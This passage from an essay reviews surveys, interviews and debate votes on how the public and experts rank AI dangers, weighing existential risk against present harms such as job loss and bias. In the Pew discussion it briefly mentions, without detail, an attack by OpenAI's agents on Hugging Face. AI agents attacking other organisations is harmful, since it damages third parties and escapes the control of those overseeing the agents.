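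People can also rate a harm as likely or serious without wanting it dealt with first. A participant could rate discrimination exactly as before and still decide that governments should work on extinction risk first. Hoes and Gilardi collected answers more relevant to priorities, including rankings of the dangers and support for AI policies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

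The experiments provide the least evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that they count against a simple version of the distraction thesis about individuals, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a newspaper with one technology reporter, a committee with time for one hearing, or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The public could therefore stay as worried about discrimination as before while fewer reporters, hearings and grants were devoted to it.

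### How people rank the dangers

Later surveys mostly support Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms than about existential risks. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic about 20 possible harms from AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. More people worried about criminals, terrorists or surveillance than about AI "going rogue", though each of the 20 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in public opinion about AI, but it also published results unfavourable to the industry.

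Loss of control ranks higher in other polls. In an international poll by the research company Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026), loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, together with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, also lists loss of control among people's main concerns, but cites an American survey in which only 12% feared a catastrophic outcome. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. "Going rogue" sounds like a film plot, but a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software could say that people are losing control of AI without having extinction in mind.

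Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. When asked directly, a surprisingly high 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

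"Don't care" is a harsh reading of these answers. Voters had only two choices, and someone who cannot pay the rent may put the cost of living first whatever they expect from AI. Some may also have answered without much thought. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which surveyed 300 Americans, reports that some respondents did not take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves. But the voter poll does count against the fear that extinction has taken over people's priorities. If few voters put any AI issue near the top, concern about one AI danger can draw little attention away from the others.

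Changes over time support the same conclusion. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The spread of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came around the time of the rise, so the trend cannot show which of them caused it. Worry about work kept growing afterwards. *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The extinction debate clearly did not stop this worry from growing, though the worry might have grown faster without it. Pew finished its survey two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the results do not reflect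 public reaction to the attack.

Experts have different priorities from the public, and from one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, the second most common. In the University College London survey of AI researchers, 7% named jobs as their greatest worry and 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK. Job loss is the public's most common fear, but few of these researchers put it first. Describing the debate as a contest between extinction and present harms misses this difference, because the public and the researchers both rank extinction low.

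### Whether people use the experts' categories

These surveys ask people to judge dangers that researchers have already named and sorted. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) points out that researchers on the subject often ask about harms to society such as bias, which presumes that AI tools work. It cites a study in which people thought most risks were unlikely, except for misinformation and unhelpful answers. Someone who mainly complains that a chatbot is useless doesn't clearly belong to either side of the public debate.

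Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, to check whether people's answers fell into the experts' two groups. Answers about existential risks and answers about present harms did form separate groups. People can evidently tell the two apart when shown statements about each, but this result doesn't show whether they would make the distinction unprompted.

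*Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans, combines interviews with an analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. The researchers used software to find groups of words with related meanings, then labelled each group. The words closest to the Twitter topic they called "Existential Risk" included "destroy" and "wipe out", but also "utopia" and "singularity". People on Twitter apparently used much the same words for the best and worst futures. A newspaper topic labelled "X-risk Campaigns" combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons", which specialists usually treat as separate issues.

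The team also interviewed 57 people who worked in AI, including managers, data scientists and salespeople, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The moral question of whether to slow AI down or speed it up divided them most clearly. Those who favoured caution mentioned racial bias, the environment and the power of large companies. One interviewee, Deepak, compared today's AI companies with the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth. He said the traders could manipulate an economy, but AI companies can manipulate people. He worries about the power companies have now and what they may do with it later, so his concern does not fit neatly under either present harms or distant dangers.

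Another interviewee, Sergio, said that when he hears words like "catastrophic" he switches off and "can't take things seriously". This differs from distraction, because an alarming article might make such a reader less interested in every danger of AI. An average across readers could hide this effect if some switched off while others became more worried.

The interviews suggest that people who know AI well need not divide their worries into existential risk and present harms, as the experts do. They are weaker evidence about everyone else. The team found its interviewees through professional events on LinkedIn and structured the conversations around topics from the text analysis, and one researcher did all the coding. The paper also says that more concern about one risk need not reduce concern about others and may increase it, but it relies on other studies for this.

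Anthis and colleagues describe another way a warning can go wrong. Investors may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as "superintelligence is coming", which is a reason to build it. They cite Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI, had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. A survey of the public would miss this effect because it depends on a few people with the money or skill to act on what they hear.

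### Votes at two public events

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, the audience at a Munk Debate in Toronto voted before and after the debate on whether AI research and development posed an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it did, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. Mitchell added that the subject distracted people from real harms.

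Before the debate, 67% agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a blog post by a supporter of the losing side, and the comments beneath it, the result afterwards was first given as 61% to 39%, then corrected to 64% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because they gained votes, although nearly two thirds of voters still disagreed with them.

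The vote is a weak measure even of persuasion. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the blogger did not know how many people replied. If supporters of the motion were slightly less likely to reply, their share could have fallen by three points without anyone changing their mind. At the start, 92% had said they might change their minds.

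The vote measured public understanding even less. People who attend an evening debate on AI are unlikely to resemble Canadians in general, and a yes or no does not show what voters think the danger is or how they think it compares with other dangers. The blog post shows that someone can agree with a speaker and still misunderstand him. The blogger, who sympathised with Bengio and had watched the debate closely, took his figure of 10% to 50% to be the probability of existential catastrophe. A comment evidently written by Bengio explained that it was the probability of superhuman AI arriving.

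A better-designed survey at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite result. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The typical estimate that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Newcomers' estimates changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

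Matching each person's answers avoids one problem with the Toronto vote. But Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. At Harvard a moderator put counterarguments to a single guest, whereas in Toronto two scientists argued against the motion. Both results could be right if audiences tend to move towards whoever makes the better impression on stage. Neither audience voted on present harms, so neither event tested the distraction thesis.

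### What a survey could show about the public as an audience

Marres and her co-editors argue that AI controversies often leave lay people watching while experts and company heads debate. The results on worry do not settle this claim, because people can be very worried and still have no part in the debate.

Part of the claim is about what people believe about themselves, and a survey could test that. Researchers could give one group of nurses an article about extinction and another group an article about a faulty hospital program, then ask both groups whether they know anything relevant and whether they would speak at a public meeting. If the first group felt less able to contribute, that would support the editors. Hoes and Gilardi have similar data, because they asked participants in some of their experiments to support or sign a petition for responsible AI.

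Campaigners have run into a similar problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for AI campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because nothing in them connects with the reader's own life. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their explanation resembles Poletti and colleagues' point that a very wide controversy gives no group a particular stake. It also reverses the usual complaint about the extinction story, since these people want action on AI and find the story too weak to hold the public's attention.

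Surveys can also test whether the public accepts company heads as stewards of humanity's future, which Barkett's reading of their essays could not show. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% said they trusted independent experts to do so, and 71% wanted the government to be involved. Most Americans have evidently not accepted the companies as stewards. The preference for independent experts fits the editors' account better, although people can trust experts to decide and still want a say themselves.

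Jain's voters expect extinction but do not make AI a priority. They may think that nothing they do will matter, which would make them an audience in the editors' sense, or they may have more urgent problems. Asking them whether voters can influence how companies build AI would help to show which explanation is right.

Opinion surveys cannot establish who gets invited to hearings or whose proposals become law. People may feel involved while they are being ignored, or feel powerless just before a protest succeeds. Surveys also limit what people can contribute. The Americans in Anthropic's survey chose from prewritten lists of 20 harms and eight areas of government policy, while the French practitioners in Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel's inquiry decided for themselves which problems to list. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, and could begin the next one by asking people what AI has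 done to them before showing them any list.
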